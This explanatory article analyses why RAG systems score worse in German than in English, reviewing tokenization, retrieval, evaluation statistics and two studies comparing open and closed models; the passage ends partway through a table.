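# How reliably open and closed language models answer questions from retrieved documents in English and in German

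## How such a system works and what a language gap is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a given collection of documents rather than only what it learned in training. A component called the retriever first searches the collection for passages relevant to the question. The language model, called the generator, then receives the question and these passages and writes an answer. Companies, universities and public offices use such systems to answer questions about staff handbooks, machine manuals or examination rules.

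Developers usually train both the retriever and the language model on far more English than German, so a system can answer questions better in English than in German. The language gap is a system's score in English minus its score in German on the same measure, in percentage points. A system that answers 74% of questions correctly in English and 63% in German has a gap of 11 points. Developers can't tell from the gap alone what to repair, because the system can fail on a German question at several points between the document store and the answer.

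Take an invented case. A firm has loaded its German staff handbook into a RAG system, and a new employee asks: "Welche Kündigungsfrist gilt in der Probezeit?" (What notice period applies during probation?) One sentence in the handbook holds the answer: "In der Probezeit können beide Seiten das Arbeitsverhältnis mit einer Frist von zwei Wochen kündigen." (During probation either side can end the employment with two weeks' notice.)

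### Cutting documents into passages

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the handbook into short passages. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, give two reasons. A short passage tends to hold one idea, which makes it easier to match to a question, and long passages take much more computation. They consider 128 tokens enough for question answering and 512 a reasonable size for summarising, but add that no rule fits every case.

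A language model reads text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that its developers derived from a large body of text. Most of that text was in English, so most English words stay whole, while German words are split more often. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports an average of 1.76 tokens per word in German and 1.23 in English across six tokenizers, measured on the same sentences in both languages.

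Tokens per word is a slightly unfair measure, though. "Kündigungsfrist" counts as one word and "notice period" as two, so the German word has more to carry. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, whose figures for one OpenAI tokenizer are 1.7 and 1.3, warns against comparing languages this way. It is better to count all the tokens needed for the same content. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, did so with professional translations of English news. German took 29% more tokens than English with the tokenizer of the French company Mistral, 30% more with OpenAI's and 56% more with that of Meta's Llama 3. (These are translations out of English, and German written from scratch may run shorter.)

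A 512-token passage in German therefore holds about as much information as a passage of 330 to 400 tokens in English. If an operator sets the same token limit for both languages, the German passages will contain less, and a rule and its exception will more often end up in different passages. The exact loss varies because the retriever may use a different tokenizer from the ones Serval measured.

### Searching by words and by meaning

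Keyword retrieval ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones and corrects for passage length. A question word that does not occur in a passage adds nothing to that passage's score.

German grammar causes the most problems here. The employee's question and the right sentence share only one useful word, "Probezeit". The question uses "Kündigungsfrist", while the sentence uses "Frist" and "kündigen". The English versions share both "notice" and "probation". In German, a useless passage such as "Die Probezeit beträgt sechs Monate" (probation lasts six months) matches the question as well as the right sentence does, and may well rank higher because it is shorter.

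Inflection and compounding both make German text harder to search. German words take many different endings, and Braschler and Ripplinger (2004), in *How Effective is Stemming and Decompounding for German Text Retrieval?*, put the number of possible forms of a verb at 144. German speakers also form new compounds freely and can usually express the same meaning with a phrase, such as "Tür des Hauses" for "Haustür" (house door). English speakers write most freely formed compounds as separate words, which a search engine can match one by one.

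Search engines have a remedy for each problem. Stemming reduces related forms to a common stem, so that "kündigen" and "Kündigung" match. Compound splitting turns "Kündigungsfrist" into "Kündigung" and "Frist". Splitting is hard, partly because German often inserts a linking letter between the parts, like the *s* in "Kündigungsfrist". *Empirical Methods for Compound Splitting* gives the example of "Aktionsplan" (action plan), which a program can split into "Aktion" and "Plan" but also into "Akt", "Ion" and "Plan", since all of these are German words. Other compounds no longer mean what their parts suggest. "Frühstück" (breakfast) splits into "früh" (early) and "Stück" (piece), and searching for those two words doesn't help find texts about breakfast.

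Still, stemming and splitting compounds improve German search considerably. Braschler and Ripplinger tested both on a collection of German newspaper and magazine articles, measuring average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the list. For queries of one to three keywords, the best combination of stemming and splitting raised average precision by 60% over a search on unaltered words, and the best stemming method without splitting raised it by 23%. For long queries the gains were 35% and 11%, because a long query already contains several forms of its important words. The study is more than twenty years old, but a keyword index still matches strings of letters, so a firm that uses one on German documents without any German processing misses this gain.

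Semantic retrieval can match a question to a passage that uses different words. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The system then picks the passages whose vectors point in the direction most similar to that of the question's vector. Developers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, so that it places them close together. A well-trained model will put "Kündigungsfrist" near "mit einer Frist kündigen" although the two share no whole word.

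Two stages of training affect how well a model learns German, and English can dominate the text used in either. The first is general training on running text. The token counts in *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a recent multilingual model, come to 67% English and just under 3% German. Some of the imbalance is deliberate. For *mmBERT* (2025), Marone, Weller and colleagues raised the English share of their training text to between 10% and 34%, depending on the training phase, because the best filtered web text exists only in English.

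The second stage is training on matched pairs. In *Multi-Task Contrastive Learning for 8192-Token Bilingual Text Embeddings*, Mohr, Krimmel and colleagues (2024) point out that the popular model multilingual-e5 was trained at this stage on over 99% English data. They argue that such a mix makes a model worse in other languages. They work for Jina AI, which offers its own German-English model as the alternative, trained at first on equal numbers of documents in the two languages. But a team with a different product also found weaker results in German. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports that a retriever for scientific claims lagged in German behind English and French until the developers showed it the German examples more often, which improved German considerably and hardly hurt the other two. The team also suspected the complexity of German itself, and the experiment cannot rule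 that out. It does suggest that a good part of the weakness comes from training data, which developers can change.

Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results (hybrid retrieval). Some add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. Only the few top-ranked passages go on to the generator. A reranker can move the right passage up from place 20, but only if at least one of the searches found it. The reranker also has its own mix of languages in its training data.

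### From the prompt to the answer

The system now assembles the prompt from the instructions, the chosen passages and the question. Developers often write the instructions once, in English, and use them for every language. The German employee's question then reaches the generator with English instructions.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which covers English and Chinese, tells the model to output a fixed sentence when the documents do not contain the answer, and counts a refusal when that sentence appears. If a German system uses an English sentence for this, the user may get a refusal in English, or the model may sensibly translate the sentence and a program that looks for the English wording will miss the refusal.

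The token count matters again here because the generator can read only a limited number of tokens at once and most providers charge by the token. Suppose a developer reserves 2,000 tokens for passages. If a typical passage takes 200 tokens in English, ten fit. By Serval's ratios, the same passages take 258 to 312 tokens each in German, so only six or seven fit. A system that always passes on a fixed number of passages avoids this loss, but costs more to run in German.

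The generator then writes an answer, which may be in a language other than that of the question. Such a wrong-language answer is a particular risk when the passages are in English and the question is in German. Researchers score these answers differently. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) counts an answer as correct only if it is in the language of the question, whereas *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports answers that are right but in the wrong language as a separate share. Answering the employee with "Two weeks" would be a failure under the first rule and a right answer in the wrong language under the second. The scoring rule alone can therefore widen or narrow a gap in correctness.

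The generator may be an open or a closed model. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and run the model on their own machines. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and many of Mistral's models are open. A closed model, such as Google's Gemini, is available only through its owner's service. A firm that uses a closed model must therefore send passages from its confidential documents to an outside service, whereas it can run an open model without sharing them. Other researchers may also be unable to repeat a test of a closed model later, because its owner can alter or withdraw it.

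Openness does not by itself make a model better or worse at German. Open models in a comparison are often much smaller than closed ones, so an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of openness. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Language Equality has a Price*, where the open models range from 8 to 675 billion parameters. Open and closed models can also share a tokenizer, as OpenAI's closed GPT-5 family and open gpt-oss models do.

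### Four measures on one question

The hit rate, which measures only the retriever, is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages include the one containing the answer. The other measures describe the response the user gets. Correctness is agreement with a reference answer that the test's makers wrote beforehand, as judged by a person or another language model (an LLM judge). Faithfulness means that the retrieved passages support the answer, whether or not it is true. Abstention means saying that the passages do not contain the answer.

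These come apart more easily than one might expect. Here are five things that could happen to the employee's question, where the reference answer is two weeks:

| Passages retrieved | Answer | Hit | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right sentence | Two weeks | yes | yes | yes |
| The right sentence | Four weeks | yes | no | no |
| Only an outdated page that gives four weeks | Four weeks | no | no | yes |
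| Only a passage on how long probation lasts | Two weeks | no | yes | no |
| Only a passage on how long probation lasts | The passages do not contain the answer | no | no (abstention) | does not apply |

The case in the fourth row is plausible because two weeks is also the statutory notice period during probation in Germany, and a model may well have learned that in training. The employee gets a true answer, but nothing in the handbook passages supports it, and in a firm with a different rule the same behaviour would produce a false one.

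Abstaining is the best thing the generator can do when the retrieved passages lack the answer, but it is a failure when they contain it. A test therefore needs questions for both cases. For the unanswerable questions, Chen and colleagues supply only passages that are related to the topic but do not contain the answer.

### Splitting the gap

Overall accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, ties the retriever and the generator together:

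A = h·a1 + (1 − h)·a0

Here h is the hit rate, a1 is accuracy on the questions for which the system retrieved the right passage, and a0 is accuracy on the rest. a0 is usually low but above zero, because the model sometimes answers correctly from its training data or by guessing. An abstention counts as incorrect, so A alone favours a system that guesses over one that abstains when the right passage is missing.

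Some invented figures show how the formula divides a gap. In English, h = 0.80 and a1 = 0.90. In German, h = 0.70 and a1 = 0.86. In both languages, a0 = 0.10.

English: A = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.740

German: A = 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.632

The gap is 10.8 points. How much of it comes from retrieval? One could give the German system the English hit rate and leave everything else alone. Its accuracy rises to 70.8%, a gain of 7.6 points. But one could equally start from the English system and give it the German hit rate, and then accuracy falls by 8.0 points. The two answers differ because a hit is worth more to a generator that makes better use of it. Neither starting point has a better claim than the other, so the usual way out is to average over the two languages:

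Retrieval part = (difference in h) × (average of a1 − a0) = 0.10 × 0.78 = 0.078

Generation part = (average h) × (difference in a1) + (1 − average h) × (difference in a0) = 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.030

Of the 10.8-point language gap, 7.8 points come from retrieval and 3.0 from generation. A firm with these numbers should work on its German search before it looks for another language model.

The split is only arithmetic, and it can mislead in two ways. First, the German a1 covers only questions on which the German retriever succeeded. If those questions are the easy ones, the German generator looks better than it is, and the split attributes too much of the gap to retrieval. Giving the generator the right passage for every question, in both languages, removes this bias. Second, the retriever seldom returns the right passage alone. A weak retriever also returns more passages that look relevant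 but are not, and Chen and colleagues found that such passages lower accuracy even when the answer is present. The formula counts that loss under generation, although the retriever caused it.

### How much of a gap chance can produce

A test uses a limited number of questions, and another set would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures how much a score would typically move. For a share p of correct answers among n questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two scores from separate sets of questions, the squares add up:

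SE(difference) = √(SE(English)² + SE(German)²)

Suppose the invented system above answered 185 of 250 questions correctly in English and 158 of 250 in German. The gap is 10.8 percentage points. The standard errors are 2.8 points for English, 3.1 for German and 4.1 for the gap. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, so the true gap could plausibly be between 2.7 and 18.9 points. With the same accuracy on only 100 questions in each language, the interval would include zero.

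A parallel test, which puts the same questions in both languages, does better with the same number of questions. Some questions are hard in any language, and in separate sets one language may draw more of them by bad luck. When every question appears in both, that luck cancels. Only the questions with different outcomes count towards the gap. Suppose 45 of the 250 came out right only in English and 18 only in German. The gap is (45 − 18)/250, which is the same 10.8 points, but the standard error is now

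√(45 + 18 − (45 − 18)²/250) / 250 = 0.031

or 3.1 points, and the interval narrows to between 4.7 and 16.9. Separate sets would need about 440 questions per language to do as well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired comparison generally, since it costs nothing but a different calculation. A native test, whose questions speakers of each language wrote independently, has no pairs and cannot use it.

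Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but in tests of RAG systems they often are not. Answers to ten questions about the same page of a handbook tend to be right or wrong together, so they give less information than answers to ten questions about ten different pages. Miller shows how to correct for such clusters. On one widely used reading test, where many questions share a text, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

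## A university advice system tested in both languages

The most direct comparison of open and closed models in English and German comes from a system that advises university students. Afzal, Vladika and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing a Retrieval Augmented Generation using Large Language Model*, built it at the Technical University of Munich and ran it in both languages with five models. The open models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and the closed ones were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five date from 2023 or early 2024 and nobody would pick them for a new system today, but their scores still matter because they are easy to overgeneralize. They show that Llama 2 was weak in German, but they don't establish that open models in general are weak in German and closed ones are not.

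### The programmes and the questions

The documents describe 72 bachelor's and master's programmes and come from the website of a large German technical university. They cover admission, coursework, examinations, fees and deadlines. The university publishes every description in English and German, so the team did not have to translate any.

Afzal and colleagues collected frequently asked questions, asked students what they had most often wanted to know, and had GPT-4 write more questions from the programme descriptions. Two of the researchers reviewed the resulting 500 question-answer pairs, kept 200, and corrected GPT-4's mistakes in the answers. They call this dataset CurriculumQA. Some questions require a single fact, such as the length of a programme, while others require several parts of a description or a comparison of two programmes.

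The team does not report how it produced the questions in two languages. The paper's examples are all in English, which suggests that the German questions are translations and that CurriculumQA is a parallel test.

### Why the hit rate depends on the language model

The hit rate normally measures only the retriever, but here it also depends on the language model, because Afzal and colleagues also use the model before the search. The model first receives the student's question, a list of the programmes and an instruction to output only the name of the programme the student means. The system turns this output into a vector and picks the programme whose name has the most similar vector. Then the model names the topic of the question, such as costs or language requirements, and the system matches the topic to the passages in the same way. A question counts as a hit only if the first five results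 include the right topic from the right programme.

One example question is "How many ECTS points do I need for Mathematics in Data Science?" (ECTS points are European study credits.) A model that outputs "Mathematics in Data Science" has copied a name from the list, and the match is almost certain because identical texts have identical vectors. A model that starts to answer the question, or puts the name in a polite sentence, may send the search to the wrong programme. A miss in German can therefore mean either that the model did not understand the question or that it understood but did not follow the instruction. The language of the instruction may matter too. The paper includes only an English version, and the team does not report whether the German runs used a German one.

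The eight set-ups in the experiment show how little the rest of the search mattered. They combine four components:

- The ensemble retriever is a hybrid retriever that gives BM25 and semantic search equal weight.
- The child-parent retriever searches passages of 300 characters and then hands over the 1,500-character passage around the best match.
- In-context learning adds three sample questions with their answers to the prompt.
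- Multi-query has GPT-4 rephrase the student's question and searches with each version.

Across the four set-ups without multi-query, the number of hits for any given model and language varied by at most two questions. Switching the language model could change the number of German hits from 7 to 50. So the hit rate in this study mostly measures how well the model named the programme and the topic.

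### The hit rates

These results use the ensemble retriever without multi-query. The labels 7B and 13B give a model's size in billions of parameters, or weights.

| Model | Type | German hit rate (%) | English hit rate (%) | Language gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | open | 8.64 | 43.21 | 34.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | open | 28.40 | 50.62 | 22.2 |
| Mistral 7B | open | 39.51 | 51.85 | 12.3 |
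| GPT-4 | closed | 61.73 | 65.43 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 56.79 | 44.44 | −12.3 |

Afzal and colleagues conclude that only the closed models are competent in German and that all the open ones except Mistral do poorly. The average gap between English and German scores is 23 points for the open models and −4 for the closed ones. These averages are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two open models that do worst in German are two sizes of the same model, and the negative average for the closed models comes entirely from GPT-3.5.

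GPT-3.5 has the strangest results in the table. It found more in German than in English in all eight set-ups, and the team does not discuss this. Its German score is about what one would expect, a little below GPT-4's, but its English score is surprisingly low. In English it fell behind Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, both small open models, and barely beat Llama 2 7B.

GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be simply bad at English. OpenAI has not published its training mix, but *All Languages Matter* (2023) gives an English share of 93% for its predecessor, GPT-3. The negative gap more likely comes from the step where the model names the programme. For three of the other models, Afzal and colleagues later removed the list and let the model name the programme freely, and the hit rate rose. They do not give the size of the gain, and they did not try this with GPT-3.5. But the list was evidently lowering the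 hit rate, and if it lowered GPT-3.5's more in English than in German, the prompt caused the negative gap.

The case also shows why a small or negative gap is a poor reason to choose a model. GPT-4 has the larger gap of the two closed models, but it found more than GPT-3.5 in both languages, so it would have served a German-speaking student better.

### How many questions the gaps amount to

Afzal and colleagues state that they calculated the hit rates on 82 of the 200 questions. The figures are all multiples of 1/81, however. Seven hits out of 81 make 8.64%, and no whole number of hits out of 82 does. Presumably one question dropped out. Converted back into questions, the results look like this:

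| Model | German hits of 81 | English hits of 81 | Difference | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 35 | 28 | 22.2 to 47.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23 | 41 | 18 | 7.6 to 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 42 | 10 | −2.9 to 27.6 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 53 | 3 | −11.1 to 18.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 36 | −10 | −27.6 to 2.9 |

The intervals use the standard error for separate sets of questions. If the questions were the same in both languages, a paired calculation would probably narrow the intervals, but the team does not report how many questions had different outcomes in English and German. For Mistral 7B, the paired interval would exclude zero if that number were at most 26 of the 81 questions (at 26, there would be 18 hits only in English and 8 only in German), which is quite possible. The same threshold applies to GPT-3.5, with the two languages reversed.

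No such number exists for GPT-4. Even under the assumption most favourable to a real difference, that the languages differed only on these three questions, chance would still be a good explanation. Three tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in four.

Repeating a run may also change the count by more than three. In-context learning gives the model sample answers when it writes its own answer, so they should not affect the search. Yet with multi-query and the child-parent retriever, GPT-3.5 had 52 German hits without the sample answers and 57 with them. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 rephrased the questions differently the second time, or that GPT-3.5 gave different outputs.

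GPT-4 did slightly better in English in all eight set-ups, by three to six questions, so a small gap may well be real. But the set-ups share their questions, so they are not eight independent tests. The same applies to GPT-3.5, although its lead in German grew to 16 to 20 questions with multi-query, which chance would not readily produce. The gaps for both Llama 2 models are too large to be due to chance on any of these calculations.

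### An embedding model for English

The system uses one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for both languages. The model's official Hugging Face page lists only English. A system built for German would normally use a multilingual model, so the German runs were at a disadvantage whether the language model was open or closed.

A second, smaller handicap is that the embedding model ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces of a text, according to another Hugging Face page, *all MiniLM L6 v2*. The short passages of 300 characters fit easily, but a passage of 1,500 characters has about 250 words in English, which is already close to the limit. German text of the same length breaks into more pieces, so the model ignores a larger part of the passage.

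The embedding model alone cannot explain the gap. All five language models used it, and GPT-4 still had 50 German hits, while Llama 2 7B had 7.

The English embedding model may have hurt the weaker language models more, though. When a language model copies the programme's name exactly, the quality of the embedding hardly matters. But suppose a student asks in German about "Informatik" and Llama 2 outputs "Computer Science". A multilingual embedding model would place the two names close together, but an English one may not, and the search would then fail even though Llama 2 had understood the question. The team does not list the models' outputs, so it is unknown how often this happened. A second run with a multilingual embedding model would have shown how much of the gap came from the embedding.

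### Help from GPT-4

Multi-query raised the hit rate for every model in both languages, which Afzal and colleagues present as their main finding. With the ensemble retriever, the five models together gained 30 hits in German and 26 in English, so multi-query did little to close the gap between the languages.

The open models got these higher scores with questions that GPT-4 had rephrased. A firm that runs an open model to keep its questions on its own machines could not use GPT-4 this way. It would have to let the open model rephrase the questions, and the experiment does not cover how well Llama 2 or Mistral 7B would do that in German.

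With multi-query, GPT-4 rephrases only the question and keeps the programme name that the tested model gave. If Llama 2 7B had usually found the right programme but missed the topic, several new versions of the question should have helped a good deal. In German, its hits rose only from 7 to 11. This fits a model that mostly got the programme wrong, although a failure to name topics in German could produce a similar result.

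### Size and training data

The open models were small. OpenAI has not published the sizes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Afzal and colleagues assume that GPT-4 is much larger. They suggest adding larger open models in future for a fairer comparison.

The two Llama 2 models give an idea of how much size matters, since Meta trained both on the same mix of languages. From the 7B to the 13B model, hits rose from 35 to 41 in English and from 7 to 23 in German, even though the larger model's training data had no greater share of German. Two models are too few to extrapolate to one of GPT-4's size, but part of the difference between open and closed models in this test is surely due to size.

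Size does not fully explain the German scores either. Mistral 7B had 32 German hits, 25 more than the smaller Llama 2, which is the same size. It was closer to GPT-4, which had 18 more hits than Mistral 7B. The company that trained a model would have been a better predictor of its German score than whether the model was open.

The training text is an obvious possible cause. Meta is one of the few developers to publish a model's language mix. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces its figures for Llama 2, which are 89.70% English and 0.17% German. Much of the remainder is text without a clear language, including program code. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) points out that German was still the second most common language Meta could identify. For GPT-3, *All Languages Matter* gives a German share of 1.47%, almost nine times as high.

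This comparison is suggestive at best. OpenAI has not published the mix of languages in the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the older model's mix may differ from theirs. The German share also does not show how much German text a model was trained on, because a small share of a huge collection can contain as much German as a larger share of a smaller one.

Mistral 7B would be the most informative case because it is open, small and fairly good at German, but Mistral AI has not disclosed its training mix. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) describes the Mistral models as focused on five European languages, including German. However, Mistral AI warned in *la plateforme*, the announcement of its paid service, that the version running Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 "only works in English". The Munich team did not give the version number of the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B they used, but it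 had the best German score of the three open models. A developer's list of supported languages can therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do, so an operator has to test it.

Later open models were trained more on languages other than English. For example, 8% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was multilingual, and the model was also tuned for German. However, *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates that widely used open models still learn mostly from English.

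### Were the answers worse in German?

A model can still answer badly when it is given the right passages, so Afzal and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance, coherence and fluency. They considered faithfulness the most important and published its grades for both languages. For each model, language and set-up, they sampled 20 answers, 10 written from the right passages and 10 from the wrong ones.

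Averaged over all five models and eight set-ups, answers based on the right passages scored 3.48 in German and 3.50 in English. Answers based on the wrong passages scored higher in German, at 3.00 against 2.54. If these grades were reliable, the models would answer about as well in German as in English once the search had found the right passages, and the whole gap between the languages would come from the search.

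The grades vary too much to support that conclusion. Each is an average over about ten answers. With multi-query, the child-parent retriever and sample answers, Mistral 7B scored 2.6 in German when it had the right passages and 4.5 when it had the wrong ones. For Llama 2 13B in English, Afzal and colleagues report 4.6 in one part of the paper and 3.2 in another, apparently for the same set-up with a different sample of questions. Variation this large could easily hide a real difference of half a point between the languages.

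The way answers were chosen for grading causes another problem. A model could answer from the right passages only if it had steered the search correctly. In German, Llama 2 7B did this for 7 of the 81 questions, but the sample called for ten answers. The team must have drawn on other questions from the 200 or graded fewer answers. Either way, this model's German grades cover a small set of questions that were probably easier than the rest.

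It is also doubtful that the grades measure faithfulness in the sense used here. The team expected wrong passages to lead to low grades, but an answer can be faithful to a wrong passage. GPT-4 may have been grading partly for correctness, which the team did not measure separately in either language.

### The RAG confusion matrix

Afzal and colleagues also propose a way to tell failures of the search from failures of the generator. They borrow the confusion matrix, a table that researchers use to sort the right and wrong decisions of a classifier, and sort the answers like this:

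| | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right passage retrieved | true positive | false negative |
| Right passage not retrieved | false positive | true negative |

An answer is acceptable if GPT-4 gives it the top grade of 5. Many false negatives suggest that the generator fails to use good passages, while many true negatives suggest that the search needs improvement. False positives are harder to interpret because the model may have learned the answer in training, as with the two weeks' notice in the handbook example, or GPT-4 may have graded too generously. The matrix has no separate cell for abstentions, so one could also count as a false positive if GPT-4 gives it a 5 for acknowledging that the passages do not help.

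The rows correspond to two of the quantities in the formula for overall accuracy: the top row gives a1, the success rate with the right passage, and the bottom row gives a0, the success rate without it. In English, with multi-query and the ensemble retriever, GPT-4 had ten acceptable answers out of ten for faithfulness with the right passages and five out of ten with the wrong ones. Its hit rate in that set-up was 75.3%. The expected share of acceptable answers is then

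0.753 × 1.0 + 0.247 × 0.5 = 0.877

or about 88%. The hit rate has to come from the larger test, because the team fixed the proportion of right and wrong passages in the sample at half and half.

The same calculation for German would show whether the generator adds to the gap, but the paper only has matrices for three English runs: this one, one for Llama 2 7B and one for Mistral 7B. The team chose these as the best set-ups by faithfulness. Yet GPT-4 scored 4.8 in German with multi-query and the ensemble retriever, higher than the 4.7 and 4.6 of the two open models in the chosen English set-ups.

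Even a German test of the same size would have been too small to settle much. With the right passages, both open models gave nine acceptable answers out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and almost 100%. Detecting a ten-point difference between the languages would require hundreds of answers in each.

People also graded some of the answers, but only in English and for a sample of 30 questions. When the models had the right passages, people gave Mistral 7B 3.4 for faithfulness, compared with 4.2 from GPT-4, and gave Llama 2 13B 2.7, compared with 3.2 from GPT-4. The two grades for GPT-4's own answers were almost the same, 4.3 and 4.4. Afzal and colleagues justify using GPT-4 as the judge by citing earlier evidence that such grades are as good as human ones, but their own check only partly supports this.

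GPT-4 was one of the models tested, but it also helped write the questions, rephrased them for the other models and graded the answers. No human graded the German answers, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-4 was equally strict in both languages. If it gave German answers half a point more than equally good English ones, the scores would hide a real gap of that size.

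## German questions answered from English or mixed documents

In many organisations the documents are in English but some users ask questions in German. The generator must then read one language and write in another. In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) tested how well five language models do this. They gave every model the right articles for each question, so the gaps they measured come from the generator, not the search.

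When given English articles, all five models answered fewer German questions correctly than English ones. The gap was 5 to 9 points and about as large for the closed models as for the open ones. For some models, much of the gap seems to come from answering German questions in English, which XRAG counts as an error even when the content is right.

### How XRAG works

The questions are about news articles from June to November 2024, a period that the training data of models such as GPT-4o does not cover. The models therefore had to rely on the articles. Without the articles, they answered only 6% to 15% of the English questions correctly.

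Every question requires information from two articles. For example, one question is how much Walmart and ALDI together donated to victims of Hurricane Helene. One article mentions $10 million from Walmart and another mentions $1 million from ALDI, so the model has to find both sums and add them. It also has to ignore six distracting articles on related topics, such as Walmart Canada's $750 million in donations over the years and ALDI's gift of £2,000 to charities in Gloucestershire. The distracting articles all appeared at least two weeks before the two useful ones, so they are unlikely to contain the answer.

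GPT-4o drafted the questions and answers in English. Annotators then checked 2,950 drafts and kept about 1,500, correcting some of the answers. Professional translators put 1,000 of these into German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, so XRAG has the same 1,000 questions in five languages. The questions are hard enough that people who read the two articles carefully scored 85% on a sample of the English ones.

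Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large) grade each answer, and the majority decides. A separate program detects the answer's language and marks the answer as an error if it is not in the same language as the question. Liu and colleagues compared the judges with human graders on 1,500 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). All the questions in that comparison were in English, so it is unknown whether the judges are equally reliable in German.

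The three judges are among the five models tested, and GPT-4o also wrote the questions. Liu and colleagues warn that this may favour GPT-4o. Such a bias would probably raise its scores in both languages, so it is a bigger problem for ranking the models than for measuring the gap.

### The gap with English articles

These are the results for the 1,000 questions when all eight articles are in English. The relative gap is the language gap divided by the English score.

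| Model | Type | English (%) | German (%) | Language gap (points) | 95% interval (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 62.4 | 55.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 to 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 42.8 | 37.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 to 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Nova Pro | closed | 54.0 | 44.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.6 | 17.0 |
| Mistral Large | open | 43.3 | 36.5 | 6.8 | 2.5 to 11.1 | 15.7 |
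| Command R+ | open | 45.7 | 39.8 | 5.9 | 1.6 to 10.2 | 12.9 |

Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. The intervals in the table use the standard error for separate sets of questions, so they are probably too wide for a parallel test. Even so, none of them includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the five gaps.

Open and closed models do not clearly differ in the size of their gaps. The largest and smallest gaps both belong to closed models. On average, the closed models lost slightly more points (7.0 against 6.4), while the open models lost slightly more in relative terms (14.3% against 13.4%). These differences are too small to be meaningful. Even the gaps of the two extremes, Nova Pro and Claude, differ by only 3.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.1.

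Mistral Large and Command R+ each have more than 100 billion parameters and were built for several languages, including German. The divide that Afzal and colleagues saw with much smaller open models disappears with models like these, as one would expect if size and training data caused it.

All five models scored lower in German than in English, by an average of 6.8 points, and each lost more in German than in Spanish, where the average drop was 4.3 points. Some models' scores dropped much further in Chinese and Arabic. Mistral Large, for example, fell from 43.3% in English to 18.9% in Arabic. Claude, unusually, scored 1.1 points lower in German than in Arabic.

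The distracting articles lowered accuracy more than the change of language did. GPT-4o answered 62.4% of the English questions correctly with the distracting articles and 75.4% with only the two useful ones. Claude's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 67.6%. Across the five models, the distracting articles lowered accuracy by 13 to 25 percentage points. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison only in English. If the effect is similar in German, an operator may help German users more by giving the model fewer irrelevant passages than by finding a model with a smaller language gap.

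Letting the model reason in writing before it answers also helped. It raised Nova Pro's average score across the four languages other than English from 49.8% to 57.2%, and the newer Claude 3.7's from 47.7% to 63.8%. There are no English scores for the same prompt, so it is unclear whether written reasoning narrows the gap with English or helps equally in every language.

For this comparison the team used one judge, GPT-4, instead of three. Without written reasoning, Nova Pro averaged 41.4% with the three judges and 49.8% with GPT-4 alone. If nothing else changed, the choice of judges moved the score by about 8 points, and four of the five models lost less than that by switching to German. English and German scores are therefore comparable only if the same judges graded both.

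### German questions with English answers

The prompt included an instruction to answer in the language of the question, but the models did not always follow it. Liu and colleagues chart how often four of the models answered in English instead. For German questions, the rates appear to be 3.7% for GPT-4o, 7.2% for Claude, 12.3% for Mistral Large and 1.0% for Command R+. The chart does not include Nova Pro.

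How much of the language gap does this explain? A wrong-language answer lowers the score only if its content was right, since a wrong answer would have counted as an error in any language. Let w be the share of answers in English and A the accuracy in German. Because A counts every English answer as an error, accuracy among the answers that were in German is A/(1 − w). If the English answers had the right content equally often, the language rule cost the model

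w × A/(1 − w)

For GPT-4o, that is 0.037 × 0.559/0.963 = 0.021, or 2.1 points. The results for all four models are:

| Model | Answers in English (%) | Language gap (points) | Estimated part from wrong-language answers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Large | 12.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
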